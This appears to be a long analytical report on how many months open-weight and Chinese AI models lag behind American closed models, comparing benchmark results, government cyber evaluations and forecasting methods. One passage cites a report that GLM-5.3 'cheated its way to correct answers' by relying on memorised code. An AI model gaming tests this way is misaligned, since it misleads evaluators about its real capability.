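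Other testers' results from late 2025, such as METR's test of task length, point to the longer figure, at least for work that models do as agents. According to a reader's comment under *how far behind are open models*, METR's most recent result for a Chinese model at the time was for the November 2025 version of Kimi K2. It completed about 50% of tasks that take humans 58 minutes and 80% of tasks that take them 15 minutes. That put it level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, a lag of more than eight months. This is a second-hand report on one model, measured with a method that METR has since replaced, so it cannot show a trend.

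CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in the same month and did not estimate the lag, but its scores allow a rough estimate. Anthropic's Opus 4 was five and a half months older but did better on software engineering (67% against 56% on SWE-Bench Verified) and on CVE-Bench, a cyber test (67% against 51%). The lag in those skills was therefore longer than five and a half months. In mathematics, Kimi K2 Thinking was about level with GPT-5, which was three months older. It scored 93% to GPT-5's 92% on problems from a Stanford competition, but was 8 points behind on another set of problems.

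### January to September 2026

Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in its October 2025 analysis. The increase means little because the October estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes the new figure. The gap in ECI points also barely changed, from 7 (interval 0 to 14) to 8 (interval 7 to 11). The periods also differ greatly in length, with the October analysis covering nearly three years and the newer one five months.

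Epoch AI gives two reasons why the four-month estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best models. Both reasons probably applied in 2025 too, so they affect estimates of the lag's size more than estimates of whether it is growing or shrinking.

CAISI's estimates for 2026 are longer. In May it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, a result that others dispute, and in July it judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. This looks like a gain of two months, but CAISI's own scores do not support it:

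| CAISI's scores, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | GLM-5.2 (June) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 75% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 44% | 42% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 75% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |

All four differences are within the margins of error, as are those on three mathematics tests. Outside cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 was hardly better than a model released two months earlier, so the lag there should have grown by up to two months. The two figures also come from different benchmarks and different ways of counting months, which could easily explain the apparent gain.

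The research firm SemiAnalysis makes a stronger claim of narrowing. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the record into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match each era's first leading closed model. In the first era, this took until July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the reasoning era, it took 8.5 months, from o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated DeepSeek R1 in May 2025. In the current agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

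The halving arguably deserves little weight, because each era contributes only one or two pairs of models. A fall from 8.5 months to six is also well short of a half. The result depends heavily on R1, which fell 12 points short on a scale where the best model of the era scores 100, so the analysis dates the match to the May update instead. If the original R1 counts as a match, as it does in Raschka's 130-day estimate, the lag for the reasoning era is about four months and has not shortened since.

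Kimi K3's lag on the ECI was about five months, give or take two, which is compatible with nearly every estimate from the previous year. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged it at least four months behind and probably six. That is a shorter lag than before, but thezvi adds that more now happens in each month, so a shorter lag can correspond to an equally large gap in capability. thezvi also places the model's preliminary ECI exactly on the Chinese trend line, which would mean that K3 continued the usual pace of progress, whereas scaling01's figures put it somewhat above the line.

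Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at 5 ECI points on 1 September, compared with Epoch AI's average of 8 for the spring. This does not establish that the gap narrowed, because Kimi K3's interval is about four points wide and a single day soon after a strong release is bound to show a smaller gap than a five-month average. Mozilla also used METR's data on task length to estimate a lag of 4.4 months, which implies that the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. Mozilla's figure is close to Epoch AI's, although Mozilla campaigns for open models and, according to Tom's Hardware, its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy.

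Averages like these combine skills in which the lag has moved in opposite directions. Dborin's average over 18 measures stayed just under five months throughout, although the lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two and most of the others grew. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, in an analysis listed in its *Open-weight models*.

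### Cyber capabilities

Government testers have measured the lag in hacking skills more closely than any other, because it is the time defenders have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI's earlier internal tests found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

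Part of AISI's evidence comes from 70 short tasks, which it kept the same so that it could compare models over time. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 require more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both lags are below the 2025 range, so the lag on these tasks has probably shrunk, though AISI gives no margin of error for its estimates in months.

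The other part consists of simulated company networks, in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. The main one has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released. V4 Pro's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, which is outside AISI's headline range, but that range describes GLM-5.2. Seven months is also within the range for 2025, so the results on these networks show no clear narrowing of the lag. AISI considers the networks the weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models, because it did not tune them to bring out the models' best performance.

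CAISI, using different tests, also found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 dates from February, and AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In CAISI's testing on a set of 285 security puzzles, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. AISI warns that catching up with the February models does not predict how soon open models will match the April ones.

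UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together a week after its release. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The agencies did not convert these results into a lag in months. Their overall cyber rating for Kimi K3 is based on a single benchmark with 41 tasks and has a wider interval than other models' ratings, so any lag calculated from it would be very rough.

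Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and its lag depends on the test. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared it to their company's Mythos Preview, announced in April. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that on one benchmark GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be chance, so on this test the lag was about four months.

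Broader tests gave longer lags. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on a version of the ECI that covers only cyber benchmarks. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 attack scenarios, the best result the company had recorded for an open model. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), closed models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2, eight months before GLM-5.3. In Irregular's separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the company examined. Some scores may therefore overstate the model's skill, though Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too.

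AISI put the cyber lag at four to seven months in July, and Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. This does not show that the lag grew, because the tests are different and the ranges overlap.

### The end of 2026

On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap between the best open models and the leader seemed to narrow and then widen sharply in the autumn. On 30 April the best open models scored 54, 6 points behind GPT-5.5's 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The gap was 3 points on 1 September and again in October, when Willison, a programmer who reviews new models on his blog, reported 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. In late November Tom's Hardware reported 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for the new leader, Claude Fable 5.2, a gap of 18 points.

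The gap on Artificial Analysis' index grew from 3 points to 18 in about a month. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell by 8 points because the tests had changed, not because the model had become worse. The American lead did grow, because Fable 5.2 was a new and stronger model, but the increase can't be measured by comparing scores from two versions of the index.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index, which allows comparisons over time, and puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

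Raschka's release-day figures for the lag have fallen from 130 days for DeepSeek R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These are three of the strongest Chinese releases in nearly two years, so they show the lag at its low points, not its average. Cloutier and colleagues count one release from OpenAI or Anthropic every 51 days on average in the present era, so a small scoring error that matches a Chinese model with the next American one up or down can change the lag by a month or more. The fall from 95 days to 64 is within that margin. The overall fall from 130 to 64 is more likely to be real, but three points are too few to be sure.

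| Date | Tester | Comparison and scale | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to Dec 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American, ECI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Jan 2023 to Oct 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed, ECI | 3.5 on average |
| Jan to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed, ECI | 4 on average, 6 by a stricter rule |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Chinese and American, own scale | 8 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, own scale | 6 |
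| July 2026 | AISI | Open and closed, cyber | 4 to 7 (6 to 10 in 2025) |
| Aug 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Open and closed, own benchmarks | 4.8 to 6 |
| Sept 2026 | Mozilla | Open and closed, task length | 4.4 |
| Oct 2026 | Barry | Open and closed, cyber ECI | 6 to 7 |
| Dec 2026 | Raschka | Open and closed, Progress Index | 3.1 |

The table omits the nine-month lag reported in the news in November 2026 because nobody had measured it. Tom's Hardware wrote that the lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six, as the United States tightened its rules on chips and American companies made distillation harder. It did not show how it arrived at nine, but the figure is plausible. If no developer releases a better open-weight model than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag that Raschka put at 93 days will reach nine months at the beginning of June 2027, and Moonshot's next major model may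 not arrive until about then.

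## Why measurements of the same gap disagree

On 5 October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind their American rivals, a record low. It compared DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on a benchmark called LiveBench, with Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 83.4, according to ABC Color's *China redujo "drásticamente" la ventaja de EE.UU. en IA* (2026). In late November the gap, calculated the same way, was 28% on a different test, the Artificial Analysis index, and between different models. The leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The leading American model was the newer Claude Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists at 65.

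### What a percentage leaves out

The percentage gap between the same two models depends on the scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2 are 28% apart on the Artificial Analysis index, but only 8% apart on the same company's Progress Index, where HeadTopics reports they scored 337 and 368 in early December. The lag in time can't be calculated from either percentage. Raschka puts it at 93 days, counted from when Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score to 3 December.

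A percentage gap also shrinks as scores approach a test's maximum, even if the lag in time stays the same. Suppose two countries' models improve along the same S-shaped curve, with one country always six months behind, and the odds of a right answer grow 2.7-fold every six months. When the leader scores 88%, the follower scores 73%, which is 17% below the leader's score. Six months later they score 95% and 88%, a gap of 8% measured the same way, and after another six months 98% and 95%, a gap of 3%. A newspaper could truthfully report that the gap had fallen from 17% to 3% in a year, although the follower was still six months behind.

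Bloomberg Intelligence's series looks similar, with a gap of 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after September. The ceiling cannot fully explain the narrowing, because the scores were still in the low 80s. Fable 5.1's odds of a right answer were only 1.17 times those of V4.1 Flash, so the two models were close on this test. Converting the gap to months would require knowing when an American model first matched V4.1 Flash's score of 81.1. The 2.3-point difference might amount to a few weeks if American scores on LiveBench had been rising quickly, or half a year if they had stalled.

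The Straits Times reported that V4.1 Flash also ranked only sixth and that just three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Robert Lea, who wrote the Bloomberg Intelligence report, cautioned that such rankings shift. He was mainly interested in market share, and for that purpose it is useful to know that a cheap model scores close to an expensive one.

Stanford University's annual AI Index led to even bolder headlines. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, the 2026 edition put Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". The 2025 edition had put the American lead at 9.3% in January 2024 and 1.7% in February 2025.

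Stanford calculated those earlier percentages from Chatbot Arena ratings, whose zero point is arbitrary, so a percentage of a rating has no fixed meaning. If the leader is rated 1,500, a lead of 2.7% is about 39 points, which means that users prefer the leader's answer 56% of the time. Adding 1,500 points to every rating would reduce the lead to 1.3% without changing how often users prefer the leader's answer. The two editions also disagree slightly about February 2025, since the later one reports that DeepSeek R1 briefly matched the best American model that month. The fall from 9.3% to 1.7% is too large to dismiss and fits the fall in the lag over the same period, but the rise from 1.7% to 2.7% could easily be noise.

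The measured gap also depends on the choice of questions. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Kimi K3 at 57 and Claude Fable 5 at 60. After revising its index twice, the company scored the same two models at 44 and 50, so the gap doubled from 3 points to 6 although the models had not changed.

This could be because the new tests are harder and more of them are private. On harder tests, strong models that used to score close together near the top now score further apart. In the September revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had saturated it, and doubled the weight of private, held-out tests to 40% to make the index harder to game. How much each change contributed cannot be worked out from the totals.

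### Public and private benchmarks

The clearest evidence on private tests comes from the analysis of 17 benchmarks that found the open-closed gap smallest around DeepSeek R1. It dates from soon after DeepSeek V4 Pro's release in April 2026 and applies the threshold method to about 110 data points from nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Comparing only Chinese open models with closed ones gave nearly the same results from mid-2024 on.

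The analysts' main explanation is that developers of open models train towards the public tests. Some may fail to remove benchmark questions from their training data. Others may train the model on similar tasks until its score rises, which improves the score more than it improves the model. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, similarly thinks that public benchmarks are easier to overfit and that American labs have a better idea of which abilities matter, yet he builds open models at the research institute Ai2 and is one of their best-known advocates. He mentions such complaints about Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, but says errors in how Alibaba ran the model may explain some of its odd behaviour.

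American developers can also train towards public tests, so this explanation holds only if Chinese developers do it more. The 17-benchmark analysts speculate that large closed labs concentrate less on benchmark scores because they have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers.

Some of the difference between public and private tests may arise because they measure different skills. All three benchmarks that the analysts class as reasoning are private, and open models were furthest behind on reasoning. If open models are weaker at reasoning, the private tests would show a longer lag even if nobody had trained on the public ones. The scores also differ in quality. For older public benchmarks such as MMLU, many scores come from developers, who choose settings that suit their models, whereas a single tester usually runs a private benchmark on every model.

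Other errors make the private lag look too long. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the eight private benchmarks. Companies that test their models on the ARC-AGI puzzles through an online service also receive the questions. Both kinds of exposure mostly help closed models, which then pass each threshold earlier than they otherwise would.

Hosting could also add to the measured gap. People who own private tests do not want to send the questions to a Chinese developer's servers, so they often run the open model at a third-party hosting company. Artificial Analysis (2026) explains that these companies do not always run the model faithfully, because they store the weights with less precision to save money, write their own low-level code and sometimes introduce bugs. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* measures the loss in accuracy by running the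 same tests at each host and on a copy that Artificial Analysis hosts itself, whose score counts as 100%. Closed models avoid this problem because their developers have a strong incentive to run them properly.

Bad hosting is probably not the main cause, though, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on processors it rented itself and still found a lag of about eight months. Training aimed at the tests and a real weakness in reasoning are more likely causes, but results from the 17 benchmarks can't distinguish between them.

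### CAISI and DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation, published on 1 May 2026, is the most disputed measurement of the gap. The agency ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and three American models on nine benchmarks in five domains:

| CAISI's scores, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
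| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

The third American model, GPT-5.4 mini, is small and cheap, and CAISI used it mainly to compare costs. "Semi-private" means a few outside companies may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language.

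CAISI concluded from its fit of all the data that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's technical report used different benchmarks, and CAISI found that V4 Pro looked about as capable on those as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

The table partly supports both conclusions. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, and was a point behind on GPQA-Diamond. Those five tests alone would support the conclusion that it was about two months behind. On the other four it was behind by 5 to 17 points, with the three largest differences on the two held-out tests and the cyber test. Every model scores close to the maximum in mathematics, which counts for no more than cyber or abstract reasoning because the domains have equal weight.

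DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind the leading systems, according to crypto.news' *DeepSeek says its new V4 models trail OpenAI and Google by months*. CAISI inferred the two-month figure from benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen. CAISI's own estimate is about eight months, which is not far from the upper end of DeepSeek's range, so the agency and the company disagree less than the two-month figure suggests.

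Critics object to CAISI's figure because of the agency's motives, its secrecy and the figure's disagreement with other indexes. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the agency probably has a political agenda. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls, and a long Chinese lag suggests that the controls are working. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations immediately drew that conclusion, and in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* he took the model as evidence that the American lead was holding. Outsiders also cannot rerun PortBench.

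CAISI's chart shows the two countries' trend lines moving apart, while The Decoder points out that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had stayed roughly constant. On that index, yaroslavvb put V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind, the smallest lag he had recorded. Epoch AI's average lag for open models in early 2026 was also shorter than CAISI's figure, at four months, or six under Epoch's stricter rule.

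CAISI took several precautions. It fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop tests that V4 Pro did well on. It used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, with reasoning effort at the maximum, and checked its installation by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. It gave all the models the same token budgets and the same software for agent tasks. It also published results that favour DeepSeek, such as the finding that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

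These precautions leave some doubts. A list fixed in advance can still lean towards areas where Chinese models are known to be weak, and a security agency is naturally interested in cybersecurity. V4 Pro's 32% on the cybersecurity test is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran the model on only some of the puzzles and inferred the other results. One CAISI chart compares DeepSeek's benchmarks with a selection of CAISI's own on which V4 Pro does worse, which makes the disagreement look larger than it is across the whole suite. CAISI also calls V4 Pro the best Chinese model only among those it has tested. On 30 April, Artificial Analysis scored two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, two points higher. If either was really better, the Chinese lag was shorter than CAISI's figure.

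There is little evidence of political bias in the measurements themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, wrote the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and V4 Pro was 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on them. CAISI scores that test differently from the foundation, but its scores for the American models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are about six points lower than the foundation's. The 17-benchmark analysis, which has no connection with the government, found an even longer lag on private tests. Eight months is a credible estimate for a mix of skills that heavily weights cyber and unfamiliar puzzles. It is too long for mathematics and science questions, and probably for everyday programming.

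The evidence that the gap was widening is weaker. In February, Lambert thought the gap was holding steady at about six months, and CAISI's Chinese trend line is based on only a few models.

### Effort, cost and real work

A model's score depends on how long the tester lets it work. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a reasoning model usually does better if it can write more of them before it answers. CAISI limited each model to a million tokens per task on PortBench and the cyber test, and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified, counting some kinds of token more heavily than others. It thinks these limits are one reason its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers'. Artificial Analysis lets a reasoning model produce as many tokens in each answer as the model's developer allows.

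A fixed budget puts a model that needs many tokens at a disadvantage, and Kimi K3 seems to be such a model. thezvi notes that all its published scores are at maximum effort, typically with far more tokens than Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol use in similar tests. Its lag would therefore probably be longer if every model had the same budget. Leading American models can also use many tokens. Fable 5.2 produced 275 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with a median of 73 million, and at $26.54 per task it was the most expensive of 73 models. A good part of the 18-point gap in November may reflect how much Fable 5.2's users are willing to spend.

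Chinese models look better when both sides have the same budget. Axios reported that Kimi K3 placed above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking in July and cost 40% less. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark, so a low price per token does not guarantee a low price per task.

The gap is wider for a company that wants to run an open model on its own machines. Mozilla's report put the best open model three points behind the leader in September. But according to Tom's Hardware, the best one that fits on a single server was 10 points behind, and the best one for a single processor was 23 points behind. Kimi K3 needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, which few people who download it will have.

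Developers also choose which scores to publish. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 test vision or agentic tasks, and that none covers cyber, long documents or advanced mathematics. He accepts that they show Kimi K3 is comparable to the leading American models at coding. It also matched Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips, a skill that helps researchers run more experiments. In the same month, UK AISI and CAISI found it significantly worse than the best American models at developing cyberattacks. Lambert expects open models to stay close in coding because they can learn from so much public code and a computer can check whether a program works.

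Benchmarks also differ from real work. Lambert complains that almost three quarters of the SWE-Bench problems come from a single software project, Django, so a model can do well on it without being good at programming in general. Cloutier and colleagues argue that nobody used DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work, although its benchmark scores were among the closest any Chinese model has come to the frontier. They think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic rich. If they are right, the gap in usefulness has narrowed more since January 2025 than the gap in scores.

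Usage is another kind of evidence, but it reflects price as well as quality. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose from hundreds of models, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Yet closed providers received 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025. The two figures are a year apart, so they cannot be compared exactly, but they suggest that customers send a lot of routine work to cheap models and pay much more for the tasks they find hard.

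### Models that the public cannot use

All these measurements compare models that testers can use, and developers have usually had their best models for some time before that. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company launched it for selected organisations on 7 April, and on 9 June it publicly released Fable 5, which has almost the same capability (about 160 on the ECI, compared with an estimated 161 for Mythos Preview). Counting from February instead of June makes the lag 15 weeks longer for the same level of capability. That may overstate the lag, because the version that staff used in February may not have been the finished one.

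Chinese developers hold their models for a while as well. What matters is the difference between the two delays:

lag between developers = lag between public models + American delay − Chinese delay

If the public lag is five months, and American companies wait six weeks before releasing a model while Chinese companies wait two weeks, the developers are about six months apart. Nobody outside the companies knows the typical delays. scaling01 guesses that American safety testing takes a month longer, which would also put the gap at about six months.

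Changes in these delays can also look like changes in relative progress. In July scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty about releasing them, and that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had already finished training. He argued that nobody would have been talking about China catching up if both had been public. By 4 September both were out and held the top two places on the Artificial Analysis index, while Moonshot was the fifth-ranked company. Part of China's apparent gain in July therefore probably came from a pause in American releases.

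Some models never become fully public. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that organisations have to apply to use Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research. Public rankings list Fable, so they may understate what the best American model can do in those two fields.

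### Choosing a measure

The best starting point for forecasting when Chinese models will reach a given American level is a lag in months, measured on a scale that stays the same over time, such as the ECI or the Progress Index. The lag could be almost twice as long on private tests, so it helps to check it there too. The Artificial Analysis index, whose tests keep changing, is better for comparing models on a particular day.

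A government that wants to know how long it has before dangerous skills become freely available needs tests of those skills. A general average is of little use, since Kimi K3 could be level with the frontier in web development and months behind in cyberattacks. The government should also count from the day a developer first had the capability, if it can find out. For a ban on sharing a model's weights, the relevant day is when they become public. Moonshot had planned to release Kimi K3's weights 11 days after the model's launch.

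A company choosing a model can mostly ignore the lag, because a cheap model that is six months behind may still do the company's work well. The company needs to know what each model costs per finished task on that work. Percentage gaps such as Bloomberg Intelligence's are a useful rough guide to which models are worth trying.

Questions on forecasting platforms usually name a leaderboard, so forecasters have to predict that leaderboard's results even if it is flawed. Users' votes and release dates are useful for predicting whether a Chinese model will lead Arena at the end of a month, while CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap would be of little help. Arena ratings, however, would be a poor guide to cyber risk.

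## Extending the trend line

The simplest forecast, called a persistence forecast, is that the lag will stay what it has been. To predict when a Chinese model will match a particular American one, a forecaster adds the usual lag to the American model's launch date. Other methods have to beat this baseline. By fitting a trend line instead, a forecaster can also predict that the lag will shrink or grow.

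### The persistence forecast

Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag from 2023 to 2025 at seven months. A persistence forecast, which assumes the lag stays the same, is therefore that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview on 7 November 2026. The shortest and longest lags in that period, 4 and 14 months, give a range from early August 2026 to early June 2027.

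The range extends so far into 2027 because GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year. According to Epoch AI, o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. A forecaster who considers GPT-4 exceptional can reasonably ignore the 14-month figure.

The date to count from is also somewhat uncertain, because Epoch AI counts from public releases and only selected organisations got Mythos Preview. OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5 Pro, a model of similar strength, on 23 April. Counting from that date moves the forecast only to late November.

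Epoch AI's seven-month average covers only the period before December 2025, so events since then are a fair test of it. The table lists every record-setting American model that a Chinese model first equalled in 2026, based on central scores in Epoch AI's ECI data of 1 September 2026.

| American model | Released | ECI | First Chinese model at that level | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5, Jan 2026 | 9.4 |
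| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | Kimi K2.5, Jan 2026 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1, Apr 2026 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | 150.3 | GLM-5.1, Apr 2026 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5.3 |

The average wait was 7.1 months. A forecaster who had predicted seven months every time would have been off by 1.1 months on average, which is very good for such a crude method.

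The test is weaker than its seven rows make it look, because they include only four Chinese models. Small revisions to the scores could also change some of the matches. Qwen3.7-Max, for example, beat Gemini 3 Pro by only half a point. The table also leaves out GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, which no Chinese model in the data had matched after almost six months. Even so, the waits suggest a narrower range for matching Mythos Preview, from mid-September 2026 to mid-January 2027.

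### Has a Chinese model matched Mythos Preview?

Mythos Preview has no ECI score of its own. Anthropic published a score only on its version of the index, and scaling01 converted that score to an ECI of 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. Two other people converted it to 161 and 161.5.

Epoch AI has since refitted the index, which raised Claude Fable 5's score from about 160 in July to 162.5 in September. If Mythos Preview still scores about a point higher than Fable 5, it would now be at roughly 163.5.

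When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. K3 turned out to be weaker than Fable. Its ECI in the September data is 157.3, and the top of its 90% interval (159.7) is just above the bottom of Fable 5's (159.3). No other Chinese model in the data scored higher.

Those data are too old to include Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October. Raschka found that K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, a newer model than Fable 5, on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. By this measure, a Chinese model reached the level of Mythos Preview at least three days before the persistence forecast's date.

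K3.1 Pro's lag would probably be longer on the ECI than on the Progress Index, as Kimi K3's was by about two months. If the difference is the same for K3.1 Pro, it was a little over four months behind when its weights came out, which would make it level with Fable 5, the best American model of late June. But K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the main Artificial Analysis index in late November, and Fable 5 has scored 50 since Artificial Analysis revised the index. The scores may come from different versions of the index, so they are weak evidence on whether the two models are level.

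K3.1 Pro is therefore probably close to Mythos Preview on the ECI, and may have matched it, but only an actual score could settle this. Qian wrote on 4 December that the ECI shows China nowhere close to catching up, but she was comparing China with the current American frontier, so K3.1 Pro could still have matched Mythos Preview, which dates from April. The forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 by March 2027.

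### A lag of zero on 3 December 2026

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend in how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero around 3 December 2026, about six months after Dborin wrote the piece.

He did not believe the result. When he repeated the exercise on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis, the average lag was just under five months and its trend line was almost flat. The lag had shrunk sharply in coding but grown moderately on most other measures.

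That explains much of the fall on the headline index, because agents and programming made up 58% of the index at the time. It was also a reason to doubt the fall would continue. Once the coding lag was down to a month or two, it could shrink only slightly more before open models had to take the lead, which is harder than catching up.

For a few weeks the forecast looked good. On the same index, yaroslavvb put GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind in June, and scaling01 put Kimi K3 less than two months behind in July. Then the American companies released several stronger models. On 3 December, the date Dborin had forecast, Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

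The forecast of zero was therefore wrong by three months, and the flat average by less than two months. The comparison is rough because Raschka's scale is not one of the 18 measures. Epoch AI's average of four months for the first part of 2026 is also closer to the flat average than to zero.

The forecast of zero also had a selection problem. The headline chart, which people were sharing on Twitter, showed an unusually steep fall. With 18 measures to choose from, a few will fall steeply partly by chance, and people share those.

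### Overtaking in 2027, or never

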